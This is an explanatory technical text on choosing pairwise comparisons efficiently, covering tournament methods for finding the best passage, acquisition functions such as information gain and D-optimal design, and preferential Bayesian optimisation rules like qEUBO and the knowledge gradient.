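Yan and colleagues wanted to find the passage that best answered a search query. They required each judgment of a pair to come from a different person, which ruled out methods that need a great many judgments of the same pair. They simulated several methods with 100 options and at most 1,000 judgments. In the ordered case, the better option won each judgment with probability 0.75.

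Three dueling-bandit algorithms found the best option in only 10.8%, 12.4% and 14.1% of the runs. The most successful method, designed by Charles Clarke and colleagues, compares each option with seven random opponents and drops any option that wins less than half of its comparisons. It repeats this until nine or fewer options remain, then compares every pair of them. With a second vote on each of these final pairs, it found the best option in 51.0% of the runs, using 624 to 781 judgments.

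Even this figure overstates success, because a run counted as a success if the best option only tied for first place. Several options tied for first in 290 of the 1,000 runs.

The method can lose the best option either before the final or in it. An option with a 0.75 chance of winning each contest wins at least four out of seven 93% of the time. Reducing a list of 100 to nine or fewer typically takes four rounds, so the best option reaches the final about 0.93⁴ ≈ 75% of the time. The final has the same weakness as the larger all-pairs example, because the best option's expected number of wins is only half a win higher than the second-best's.

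The methods differed less in a second case, where two equally good options were better than 98 others that were all equal. The weakest method returned at least one of the two best options in 63.9% of runs, and Clarke's method with the second vote did so in 81.4%.

Yan (2022), in *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments*, later tested more methods on the same cases. In the ordered case, a knockout tournament with ten votes per contest used 990 judgments and found the best option in 71.5% of runs. If ties are broken at random, the better option wins a ten-vote contest 95% of the time. The best option has to win only six or seven contests, so it should win the tournament about 74% (0.95⁶) or 70% (0.95⁷) of the time, which is close to the simulated result.

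A single king-of-the-hill pass with ten votes per contest would also use 990 judgments, but would find the best option only about 19% of the time. Yan also tested PARWiS, which starts with a single pass and then compares the current favourite with the option most likely to overtake it. It succeeded in 53.7% of runs but used between 17 and 68 judgments of the same pair. By the earlier calculation, Winner Stays would reach 67% after about 370 votes, but it can also need long contests.

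Yan and colleagues then used Clarke's method with real people. They took 50 questions from the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of tests for search engines, with between 5 and 130 candidate passages for each. The largest set alone has 8,385 pairs. The method needed 9,713 judgments for all 50 questions, plus 984 for the second vote on the final pairs. The researchers mixed three check pairs into every group of ten real ones and excluded people who got more than a quarter of the check pairs wrong.

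When the researchers used the two votes on each final pair separately, the two sets of results shared a best passage for only 22 of the 50 questions. Some passages were probably so close in quality that the difference hardly mattered, but one vote per pair was not enough to pick a winner reliably.

After the experiment, Yan and colleagues discovered that some passages were exact copies of others in the same set, which provided another check. For ten questions that had gone through at least one round of elimination, the winning passage had at least one copy, and there were 12 such copies in total. Nine of them reached the top five and three did not.

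## How does an algorithm pick the most informative pair?

Swiss pairing uses the rule of thumb that options with similar scores are worth comparing, whereas active selection calculates which pair to show. The software keeps track of which utilities are still plausible, scores each candidate pair by how much its answer is likely to narrow them down, and shows the rater the pair with the highest score. Researchers call the scoring formula an acquisition function. The choice of formula matters because an answer can be hard to predict and still not narrow down the utilities.

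### The loop

Suppose we want to know whether a user likes answers that advise checking recent sources. A user who likes this advice picks answer A, which includes it, over answer B, which gives only the name, with probability 0.9. A user who dislikes it picks A with probability 0.1. The software then follows these steps:

1. Give each possibility a probability. With no evidence yet, both get 0.5.
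2. Score every candidate pair with the acquisition function.
3. Show the user the pair with the highest score and record the answer.
4. Multiply each possibility's probability by the chance it gave to that answer, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If the user picks A, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the probability that the user likes the advice rises to 0.9.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out or no pair would teach enough to justify asking.

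If the user picks A again, the probability rises to 0.988.

Most applications have far more than two possibilities. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) simulates a car whose software must learn how much weight a person gives to speed, heading, lane position and distance from other vehicles. No computer can list every combination of weights, so the software draws 1,000 at random from its current distribution. It then scores 500,000 ready-made pairs of drives against all 1,000 combinations, which takes half a billion predicted probabilities.

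The loop chooses each question without planning later ones. Planning the best sequence of questions would mean considering every answer to every possible question, and no known method does this quickly for large problems. According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), choosing the question with the largest information gain at each step has no general guarantee of coming close to the best sequence.

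The same study shows how much the starting probabilities matter. When simulated users first demonstrated the behaviour they wanted, one demonstration and ten comparisons taught the software as much about driving as 30 comparisons alone. The same combination matched 35 comparisons for landing a spacecraft and 20 for moving a robot arm. But three demonstrations with the robot arm worked less well than one, because good demonstrations were hard to give on that task and poor ones pulled the starting probabilities away from the truth.

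### Unpredictable answers and informative answers

The simplest acquisition function favours the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. Let p̄ be the chance that A wins, averaged over the possibilities according to their probabilities. Outcome uncertainty is the entropy of the answer, in bits:

H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

This is 1 bit if p̄ is one half and 0 if the answer is certain. Volume removal, the method that *Asking Easy Questions* criticised, ranks pairs in the same order, because its score for two options is 2p̄(1 − p̄). *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for learning preferences, notes that volume removal often asks people to compare very similar options.

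Suppose we already know that two answers have equal utility. The user's choice between them is a coin flip, so outcome uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 bit. But in step 4 of the loop, we would multiply every possibility's probability by 0.5, which leaves the probabilities unchanged after rescaling, so we would learn 0 bits from the choice.

The comparison of A with B is just as unpredictable at the start, because p̄ is also one half. Here, though, the answer tells us something about the user. Expected information gain separates the two cases by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the user's utilities:

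information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

For the known tie, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the advice question, p is either 0.9 or 0.1, and H(p) is 0.47 in both cases, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The loop gives the same result. Our uncertainty about the user's taste is 1 bit before the answer. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, a fall of 0.53.

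The gain is usually much easier to calculate from the answers than from the tastes, because an answer has only two possible values, whereas a taste may involve thousands of weights. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used this shortcut for models with infinitely many parameters and named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies the same formula to learn how a decision-maker weighs conflicting objectives.

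As answers accumulate, the information gain from repeating a question approaches zero, but outcome uncertainty does not. If the user picks A once, the information gain falls from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, and after a second A it falls to 0.03. Outcome uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.68 and then to 0.50. It never falls below 0.47, because even a user whose taste we know perfectly gives the unexpected answer one time in ten.

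### Disagreement among an ensemble

A large neural network has too many weights for software to keep an exact distribution over them. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Each model predicts the chance that A wins, and the software asks about the pair where their predictions vary most.

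Variance separates ignorance from noise in much the same way as information gain does. For any set of predictions,

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The left side measures how unpredictable the answer is. On the right, the average is the part that comes from the rater's noise, and the variance is the part that more answers could remove. For the advice question, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, and for the known tie it gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.

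| Predicted chance that A wins | Outcome uncertainty (bits) | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models say 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| All say 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Half say 0.9, half 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.160 | 0.53 |
| Half say 0.6, half 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Half say 0.99, half 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

Disagreement and information gain can still favour different pairs. The predictions' variance is slightly larger when they are split between 0.6 and 0.4 than when they are split between 0.99 and 0.81. But with the second split, A's chance of losing is either 1% or 19%, so a single loss would be strong evidence for the models that predicted 0.81. The second split's expected information gain is therefore more than twice the first's.

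Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call ensemble disagreement a crude approximation of information gain. Their method also scores pairs by the variance of the win probability, but it gets this variance from a single model instead of training an ensemble. After training, they approximate the uncertainty in the weights of the model's last layer by a normal distribution, whose spread depends on how sharply the fit worsens when those weights change.

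### D-optimal design

D-optimal design chooses pairs that shrink the joint uncertainty about all the parameters. It suits reward models that give a weight to each feature, because, as Liu and colleagues explain, fitting such a model to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If z is the list of these differences for one pair, the information from all the answers so far is the matrix

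M = sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ

The inverse of M approximates the uncertainty about the weights, including how errors in one weight go with errors in another. We can picture the plausible weights as a cloud of points. The "D" stands for determinant, and the larger the determinant of M, the smaller the volume of the cloud. One more comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × v

where v is the current variance of the estimated utility difference between the two options. The best next pair is therefore one whose difference we know poorly and whose answer isn't too predictable.

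For example, suppose the weight on accuracy has a variance of 0.1 and the weight on politeness has a variance of 1. Two answers that differ by 2 on accuracy have v = 2² × 0.1 = 0.4, and two that differ by 1 on politeness have v = 1. If raters would split evenly on both pairs, the accuracy pair multiplies the determinant by 1.10 and the politeness pair by 1.25. The politeness pair is better, although its answers differ less. But if 95% of raters would choose the same answer from the politeness pair, its factor would be only 1.05.

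D-optimal design and information gain are closely related. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the fall in entropy is half the logarithm of the factor by which the determinant of the information matrix grows. The main difference is that D-optimal design relies on this normal approximation, whereas information gain can also handle uncertainty split between two possibilities, such as whether a person likes or dislikes the advice.

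A small volume can still leave some comparisons imprecise. With ten nearly equal options and 450 judgments, a star and a chain have the same determinant, but the average variance is 0.14 for the star and 0.29 for the chain. The chain's region of plausible utilities has the same volume because it is long in some directions and thin in others. Minimising the average variance directly is better for someone who needs every difference to be precise.

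### Where the questions go

A king-of-the-hill search with small steps can get stuck on a lower peak, and choosing pairs by information gain avoids this. The dial described earlier has a lower peak at position 30, a higher one at 80 and a valley between them. If two consistent answers have shown that 30 is better than 40, asking about that pair again might yield only 0.03 bits. If nobody has tried 80, and it could easily be much better or much worse than 30, comparing the two might yield 0.53 bits. The software would then compare 30 with 80 next, even though 80 is far from the current favourite.

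This only works if the model allows for a second peak. If it assumes that utility follows a straight line, a few answers about 30 and 40 will appear to settle the utility of 80 as well. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process instead of fixed weights on predefined features. A Gaussian process allows utility to follow many kinds of curve, and its estimates are usually least certain for settings far from those already tried.

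Information about poor options counts as much as information about good ones. Suppose we are already 90% sure that A is better than B, so another vote on that pair is worth 0.21 bits, but we are unsure about C and D, where a vote is worth 0.53 bits. The software will ask about C and D, even though we know that both are worse than A and B. With 100 options, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are between two of the top ten. Rules aimed only at finding the best option avoid wasting questions on poor ones, but those questions may be useful for a reward model. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that errors in a robot's reward function can have highly undesirable consequences, which is a reason to ask about whatever the function still leaves unclear.

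Cercola and colleagues tested the balance between learning and searching on a mathematical function with a narrow, curved valley. Each question compared a promising option with a rival. They chose the rival for its strength, for how uncertain the outcome was, or for a weighted mixture of the two. Over 38 simulated runs, an equal mixture needed the fewest questions to reach the optimum. The function had two dimensions, so the best mixture may differ for problems with more dimensions.

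### Choosing many pairs at once

Asking one question at a time can be slow. In a study reported in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, 15 people trained a robot arm, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the software to prepare each comparison. It is also hard for several raters to work in parallel, because each pair depends on the previous answer. Choosing a batch of pairs before any of their answers arrive solves both problems.

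The ten pairs with the highest scores may not make the best batch of ten, because they may all test nearly the same preference. Ten copies of the advice question score 0.53 bits each, or 5.3 in total. But our uncertainty about whether the user likes the advice is only 1 bit, so we can't learn more than that from the ten answers. Two copies together give 0.74 bits, compared with 1.06 for two questions about unrelated tastes.

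*BatchBALD* (2019) describes adding up individual scores as the usual way to apply BALD to batches, and instead calculates how much we would learn from all the answers together. Finding the best batch this way is hard because there are so many possible batches. Even after narrowing the list to the 200 pairs with the highest scores, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh would have had to check about 22 quadrillion batches of ten.

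They therefore tried several shortcuts. One, called successive elimination, finds the two most similar questions on the list of 200, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left. Another uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical tool for choosing varied sets. In a simple version, a batch of two questions with information gains q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, on a scale from 0 to 1, scores

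q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Suppose the best question has a gain of 0.53. Adding a second question with a gain of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first would give the batch a score of 0.013. Adding one with a gain of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.1 instead would give the batch a score of 0.025, so the software would choose the less informative but more distinct question.

Biyik and colleagues compared six methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 simulated users for each task. The determinantal method learned fastest on four of the tasks and successive elimination on the fifth. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs was worst or tied for worst on all five. The batch methods took about three seconds per question, while choosing questions one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds. This was partly because the batch methods chose from a ready-made list, while the slower method constructed a new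 pair for each question.

Choosing pairs in batches can also ensure that comparisons link all the items. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020) developed ASAP, a method for measuring image and video quality, in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons*. For 20 images, each batch contains 19 pairs that link all the images without forming a loop. The software gives each pair a weight of one divided by its information gain and chooses the set of links with the lowest total weight. In their simulations, choosing pairs one at a time left some images with far more comparisons than others, and this imbalance reduced accuracy more as the number of comparisons grew.

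### How many comparisons does active selection save?

Some of the early evidence comes from robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues taught a simulated car how a person wanted it to drive. Questions chosen by volume removal led to the right weights faster than questions chosen without active selection. So even a rule that gives its top score to identical options can help, as long as the software doesn't pick such pairs. In 2024, Biyik and colleagues found that their varied batches also learned faster than random questions. They reported learning curves but not how many questions the method saved. Their simulated users never made a mistake, which is the easiest case for any method that learns from every answer.

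The figures for image quality are more precise, but they use a different baseline. Mikhailiuk and colleagues simulated 200 images and counted the comparisons each method needed to reduce the typical error to 0.15 on their quality scale. ASAP needed 7,065, or 9.8 hours at five seconds each. Hybrid-MST, the earlier method that Webb and Picinali also tested, needed 10,550, or 14.6 hours. With 20 images, ASAP took 40 minutes and Hybrid-MST took two hours. One reason for the improvement is that ASAP revises the estimates for all the images after each answer, whereas Hybrid-MST calculates the value of a pair from the two images in it. For example, if B has already beaten C and then loses to A, ASAP also revises its estimate for C.

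These savings of a third and two-thirds are over another active method. None of the seven rival methods in the experiments chose pairs at random, so the results don't show how much ASAP saves over random choice. Information-based methods estimated the quality scores more accurately than the sorting methods, Quicksort and the Swiss design, but were not clearly better at putting the images in the right order. Mikhailiuk and colleagues confirmed ASAP's lead over the other active methods by drawing answers from two collections of real judgments. Other researchers have since used ASAP with human annotators. *GitRanking* (2022), for example, used it to rank the topics that programmers use to label their software.

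Very noisy answers can also cancel the advantage in estimating scores. In Webb and Picinali's 2025 simulations, for example, the Swiss design sometimes outperformed Hybrid-MST.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Every acquisition function depends on a model of what is still uncertain, so a mistake in that model affects which questions people see. Suppose the user in the first example doesn't care whether an answer includes the advice, but the model allows only for users who like it or dislike it. The user then chooses at random. If the first two votes agree, which happens half the time, the software assigns a 98.8% probability to a preference that doesn't exist and moves on. If they disagree, the probabilities return to 50:50, and the software asks the question again because its estimated value is the same as at the start. Eventually one option gets two votes ahead, and the software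 wrongly concludes that the user prefers it.

Adding a third possibility, that the user is indifferent, would help. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, indifference has a probability of 0.23 after two votes for A, so there is still reason to keep checking.

An ensemble can also be too confident. Suppose that none of the training comparisons included an answer in verse, and that five models all predict that raters will prefer verse to prose 90% of the time. Their disagreement is zero, so the software never selects a pair that compares verse with prose, even if most people dislike verse. Random selection would eventually include such a pair and reveal the mistake. Mixing some random pairs into an active design therefore gives the same protection, though some of the questions will be less informative.

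This problem is especially serious for neural networks. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, note that many acquisition functions rely on the model's uncertainty, which deep learning methods rarely represent. Cercola et al.'s approximation covers only the last layer, which has about 512 parameters when the reward model is a language model. It treats the features from the earlier layers as fixed, so it can't detect when those features are misleading. Cercola and colleagues also report that the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF in its modern form used ensemble disagreement to choose questions and found that this made performance worse on some tasks.

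*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) finds that BatchBALD sometimes fails to separate ignorance from noise, even though information gain is supposed to do this. It proposes looking at the predicted probabilities instead of the answers. If we knew the right model, its probabilities would be fixed even though individual answers would still vary, so any uncertainty about the probabilities must come from ignorance. In the paper's classification tests, the new method performed better than BatchBALD and was faster to compute, which allowed larger batches.

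## How can a search use its favourite without getting stuck?

A king-of-the-hill search with small steps can stay on the lower of two peaks because it never tries anything far from its favourite. Preferential Bayesian optimisation can avoid this while still keeping the favourite in most pairs. It chooses challengers using a statistical model of all the options, including those nobody has tried.

After the last answer, the software recommends the option with the highest estimated utility. Simple regret, the usual measure of success, is the utility of the best option minus that of the recommended one. Unlike information gain, most of the rules below score a question by how much its answer could improve this recommendation.

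### Guessing the utility of untried options

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar options have similar utilities. Suppose that, before any answers, every position on the dial described earlier has an estimated utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two positions falls with the distance d between them:

correlation = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly utility can change. If ℓ is 10, the correlation is 0.88 between positions 30 and 35, 0.14 between 30 and 50, and almost zero between 30 and 80.

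Now suppose the rater prefers 30 to 50. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, give an exact formula for how one answer changes the estimates if the rater follows Thurstone's model. When the two options start out level and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate at any position x changes by

0.80 × Cov(u_x, u_30 − u_50) / √(Var(u_30 − u_50) + 1)

At position 30, this is 0.80 × 0.86/1.65 ≈ 0.42. The estimate at 50 falls by the same amount. The estimate at 35 rises to 0.27 because it is close to the winner, even though nobody has tried it. The estimate at 80 barely changes and is as uncertain as before, so the software still has a reason to try that position.

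The effect of an answer depends heavily on the length scale, ℓ. If ℓ were 50, the same answer would lower the estimate at 80 by 0.17, because the model would treat the drop from 30 to 50 as part of a long decline. The software would then be less likely to try 80, which is the higher peak. The software usually has to estimate ℓ from the answers, and a few early answers may not be enough for a good estimate.

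### Expected improvement over the favourite

In 2010, Eric Brochu and colleagues applied this approach to animation design, where a person compares two images and picks the better one. The first option in each pair is the favourite, meaning the tried option with the highest estimated utility. The challenger is the option with the largest expected improvement. If a candidate turns out to be 0.3 better than the favourite, the improvement is 0.3, and if it turns out to be worse, the improvement is zero. For a candidate whose estimate is d above the favourite's and whose standard deviation is s, the average is

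expected improvement = d × Φ(d/s) + s × φ(d/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. A candidate can score well even if its estimate is below the favourite's. For example, if d is −0.5 and s is 1, the expected improvement is 0.20.

Brochu's rule often pairs the favourite with itself or with something almost identical, because the formula compares the candidate's uncertain utility with a fixed number, the favourite's estimate. Suppose that estimate is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The favourite's true utility may be above 1.0, so the formula gives it an expected improvement of 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 over its own estimate. A distant option with an estimate of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 scores only 0.14. The software would therefore show the favourite twice, and the answer would provide no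 information.

Nielsen and colleagues' 2014 method for adjusting hearing aids corrects this by measuring improvement over the favourite's actual utility, which is also uncertain. An option can't be better than itself, so pairing the favourite with itself scores zero. The distant option scores 0.18 and becomes the challenger. Dewancker and colleagues' software for tuning driverless cars gets the same protection by calculating the expected improvement for many plausible sets of utilities and averaging the results. Within each set, the favourite has a definite utility, so it can't improve on itself.

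The correction makes a large difference. Fauvel and Chalk (2021), in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization*, compared nine rules on 34 test functions with simulated raters. On each function, a rule earned a point for every rule it outranked. Nielsen's rule scored 111 points and Brochu's scored 23, barely more than the 21 for choosing pairs at random. Fauvel and Chalk suggest that identical pairs were the likely cause of Brochu's low score.

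### How a search can stall by leaving out its favourite

A later rule, qEI, applies expected improvement to both places in the pair, so neither place is reserved for the favourite. The letter q stands for the number of options shown. The rule chooses the options whose best member has the largest expected improvement over the favourite's estimate. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, showed that it can stall, and proposed an alternative called qEUBO, the expected utility of the best option. For two options a and b, their scores are

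qEI = average of max(0, max(u_a, u_b) − favourite's estimate)

qEUBO = average of max(u_a, u_b)

The formulas look similar, but they can lead to very different pairs. Suppose we know from earlier answers that the favourite's utility is exactly 1.0. A neighbouring option has an estimate of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Several distant options each have an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and their utilities are independent of each other.

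| Pair | qEUBO score | qEI score |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite and neighbour | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Favourite and a distant option | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Two distant options | 1.06 | 0.36 |

qEI scores a pair of distant options highest because it gives two chances of beating the favourite. But the rater's answer shows only which of the two is better. There is a 0.48 probability that both are worse than the favourite, and we can't tell directly from the answer if they are. qEUBO gives a pair a lower score if both options are likely to be poor. If a pair includes the favourite, the better option has a utility of at least 1.0, so qEUBO compares the favourite with a distant option.

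In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where each trial gives a numerical score, testing a well-measured favourite again is of little use. When each trial is a comparison, repeating the favourite can still be useful because other options can be judged against it.

Astudillo and colleagues prove that leaving the favourite out can stop the search from ever improving. In their example with four options, we know that option 1 is worth −1 and option 2 is worth 0. Options 3 and 4 are new. There is a 30% chance that both are better than option 2, with one worth 1 and the other 0.5. Otherwise both are worse, with one worth −0.5 and the other −1. In either case, we don't know which of the two is better.

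Comparing options 3 and 4 has a qEI score of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Comparing option 2 with either of them scores 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, so the software selects options 3 and 4. The answer helps to show which is better, but the chance that they are both better than option 2 remains 30%. The same pair still has the highest score, so the software selects it again. However many questions people answer, the software keeps recommending option 2, and its expected simple regret stays at 0.3.

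With qEUBO, comparing options 3 and 4 scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05, while comparing option 2 with one of them scores 0.225. The software therefore compares option 2 with a new option. If the rater picks the better option 80% of the time and chooses the new one, the probability that both new options are better than option 2 rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

### What the theorems guarantee

qEUBO is the ideal rule for choosing the last question if the rater makes no mistakes. If we recommend whichever option wins, we get the better of the two, and its expected utility is the qEUBO score. Another pair might lead us to recommend a third option instead. But there are only two possible answers, so any pair leads to at most two different recommendations. Asking the rater to compare those two recommendations directly would be at least as good, because the rater would pick the better one. The pair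 with the highest qEUBO score is therefore the best last question.

qEUBO doesn't account for later questions when choosing earlier ones, so this argument doesn't show that the whole sequence is optimal. The result for noisy raters is also weaker. If answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a question chosen by qEUBO is worth at most 0.28 units of utility less than the best question would be with an error-free rater. In the example with distant options, the best question is worth only 0.20, so this guarantee isn't useful. With the reliable rater from the dial example, for whom every utility difference counts five times as much, the loss is at most 0.056.

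Astudillo and colleagues prove that qEUBO's expected simple regret falls faster than 1/n over a long search, where n is the number of questions. Each question reduces the uncertainty about the order of the options by an amount at least proportional to the chance that the current recommendation is wrong. This uncertainty is limited, so these chances have a finite sum even if the search never ends. The expected regrets therefore have a finite sum too. More answers can't raise the expected regret, so it must fall faster than 1/n for the sum to stay finite.

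The proof assumes a finite list of options with no exact ties, and a rater whose probability of picking the better option always stays above some fixed number greater than one half. It also assumes that when one option is better than another, its expected lead stays between fixed limits. Astudillo and colleagues give two cases that meet these conditions. In the first, answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the differences in utility have a minimum and a maximum. In the second, the utilities follow a Gaussian process and the rater is equally accurate on every pair, however close the options are. Neither case covers their experiments, which combine a Gaussian process with Bradley–Terry answers.

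### How qEUBO performed in tests

Astudillo and colleagues compared qEUBO with other rules on six problems. Three were standard mathematical functions: Ackley and Hartmann, with six settings each, and Alpine1, with seven. The others were the design of a car cab, preferences among 100 kinds of sushi, and an animation of fire. For the animation, people judged which of two random versions looked more like fire, in 100 comparisons. The researchers fitted a model to these answers and used it as a simulated rater.

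Each search began with four random pairs per setting, so a problem with seven settings began with 28. The software then chose another 150 pairs. With two options per question, qEUBO had the lowest simple regret on every problem except the car cab, and qEI generally came second. The two rules usually performed similarly at first, but qEI later tended to stall while qEUBO kept improving.

Another test on Alpine1 reproduced the conditions of the theorem. The starting data included several comparisons between one good option and random alternatives, so the model had a precise estimate of the good option's utility. qEI then made little progress, while qEUBO's regret fell steadily. This situation is common in practice because people often want to improve on a product or setting they already know well.

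Asking raters to choose the best of four options reduced regret in fewer questions than asking them to choose between two. But raters have more to examine in each question, so the saving in effort may be smaller than the saving in questions.

qEUBO took between about 7 and 12 seconds to choose each pair, which could become tedious over 150 questions. Astudillo and colleagues suggest preparing the next question for each possible answer while the rater is still deciding.

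These results suggest comparing the favourite with challengers far from it, as long as those distant options might still be good. Suppose later answers reduce the distant options' estimates to 0 and their standard deviations to 0.4. Comparing one of them with the favourite then has a qEUBO score of 1.001. Comparing the neighbour with the favourite still scores 1.02, so the neighbour becomes the next challenger. The software therefore moves from broad exploration to small adjustments without a separate instruction.

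### Taking the rater's mistakes into account

qEUBO ignores the chance that the rater picks the worse option, while the knowledge gradient takes it into account. The knowledge gradient measures how much we expect the highest estimated utility to rise after one more answer. With an error-free rater, a pair with the highest qEUBO score also has the highest knowledge gradient. Wu and Gardner showed how to calculate the knowledge gradient exactly for noisy comparisons under Thurstone's model, although the Gaussian process that describes the earlier answers is still an approximation.

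If the favourite is again worth 1.0 and the rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1, a distant option with an estimated value of 0.5 beats the favourite with probability 0.36. A win raises that estimate to 1.23, so we would recommend the option instead and gain 0.23 on average. This comparison is therefore worth 0.36 × 0.23 ≈ 0.08, less than half its value with an error-free rater.

If the neighbour beats the favourite, the neighbour's estimate rises only from 0.950 to 0.958. We would still recommend the favourite, so the knowledge gradient gives the question a value of zero. Comparing two distant options also has zero value, because the winner's estimate would rise only to 0.96. In either case, several answers together might change the recommendation, but the knowledge gradient measures the effect of only the next answer.

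Wu and Gardner tested the method on six functions with two to seven settings, using 100 questions after the initial random ones. Their simulated raters got 10% or 30% of comparisons among the best 1% of options wrong. At the lower error rate, the knowledge gradient did better than every alternative on all but one function, and it also did well at the higher rate. The alternatives included EUBO, which is qEUBO for pairs, and an improved version of qEI.

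The improved qEI was competitive with both other methods, so the stalling that Astudillo and colleagues found isn't inevitable. One possible reason is that these searches began with scattered pairs rather than with a favourite whose utility was already well known.

The exact method can be too cautious if it assumes more noise than there is. On the two-dimensional Levy test function, with an error-free rater, it avoided comparing options that were close together because its noise model predicted unreliable answers. EUBO compared options close to the estimated best and ended with a smaller gap from the true optimum, 0.0182 instead of 0.0191. The difference is tiny, but it shows why the knowledge gradient is most suitable when we can reasonably estimate how often the rater makes mistakes.

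### Choosing the two options separately

qEUBO and the knowledge gradient score pairs as a whole. Some simpler rules choose the two options separately. Thompson sampling draws a plausible set of utilities at random from the model and picks the option that is best in that set. For a comparison, the software can do this twice and show the two results. This is similar to double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu introduced in 2016 for dueling bandits.

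Suppose the model gives its favourite, option A, an 80% chance of being the best. At least one of the two draws will pick A 96% of the time. But both will pick A 64% of the time, and the software must then draw again or waste the question by comparing A with itself. In Astudillo and colleagues' tests, a version of Thompson sampling generally came third, behind qEUBO and qEI. Thompson sampling is useful when many people are judging at once, because the software can give each person a fresh random draw without waiting for the others' answers.

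Fauvel and Chalk propose the Maximally Uncertain Challenge. The first option is the one with the highest estimated utility, whether or not anyone has tried it. The challenger is the option whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain, as measured by its variance. In the example above, the variance is about 0.075 for a distant option and 0.0016 for the neighbour, so the software would choose a distant option. The formula doesn't directly measure how good the challenger might be. It avoids hopeless options only because they are almost certain to lose, so the variance is low.

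The table gives the full results of their comparison. Each search began with five random samples and continued for 80 rounds, and the researchers repeated it 40 times for each function. The highest possible score was 272. A "draw" means an option chosen by Thompson sampling.

| Rule | First option | Second option | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximally Uncertain Challenge | Highest estimate | Most uncertain chance of winning | 141 |
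| Dueling UCB | Highest estimate | Highest estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty | 141 |
| Nielsen's expected improvement | Favourite | Largest expected improvement over the favourite's actual utility | 111 |
| Duel Thompson sampling | Draw | Most uncertain chance of winning | 106 |
| Dueling Thompson sampling | Highest estimate | Draw | 101 |
| Kernel self-sparring | Draw | Draw | 66 |
| Expected improvement with information gain | Highest estimate | Combination of chance of winning and information gain | 32 |
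| Brochu's expected improvement | Favourite | Largest expected improvement over the favourite's estimate | 23 |
| Random | Random | Random | 21 |

Two comparisons in the table show the benefit of including the option with the highest estimate. The Maximally Uncertain Challenge scored 35 points more than duel Thompson sampling, which chooses its second option in the same way. Dueling Thompson sampling also scored 35 points more than kernel self-sparring, which differs only in its first option. But some of the lowest-scoring rules also include a favourite, so choosing challengers well is just as important.

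The two rules that tied for first place are good choices when the software must select pairs quickly, because it can pick the first option and then search for a challenger. The results don't show whether these rules are better than qEUBO, which didn't exist yet. Astudillo and colleagues didn't include either rule in their tests. Fauvel and Chalk also found that the ranking of the rules varied considerably from one function to another.

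### When making an option is expensive

All these rules can propose comparing two new options, which is wasteful if each one takes time or money to make. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) separates the time or money needed to make an option from that needed to judge a pair. Suppose making an option and judging a pair each take ten minutes, and we have ten hours. If we make two new options for every question, each question takes 30 minutes, so we can ask 20. If we compare one new option with an old one, each takes 20 minutes, so we can ask 30. If we compare each new option with five old ones, we can make only ten new options, but we get 50 judgements.

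Erarslan and colleagues simulated these three approaches with EUBO. When making an option and judging a pair took similar resources, comparing each new option with the previous one gave the lowest regret. When making an option took much more than judging, comparing each new option with five earlier ones was better. When judging took most of the resources, making two new options for each question worked best, but reusing the previous option was only slightly worse.

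A favourite that can be stored can serve as the old option without adding to production costs, but some options don't last. Erarslan and colleagues worked with makers of plant-based meat alternatives, who push ingredients through a heated machine and must judge the product while it is warm. The makers can compare each sample only with the previous one, so the comparison graph is a chain, which gives imprecise estimates for unrelated options. The Gaussian process can reduce this problem because an answer about one sample also provides information about others made with similar settings.

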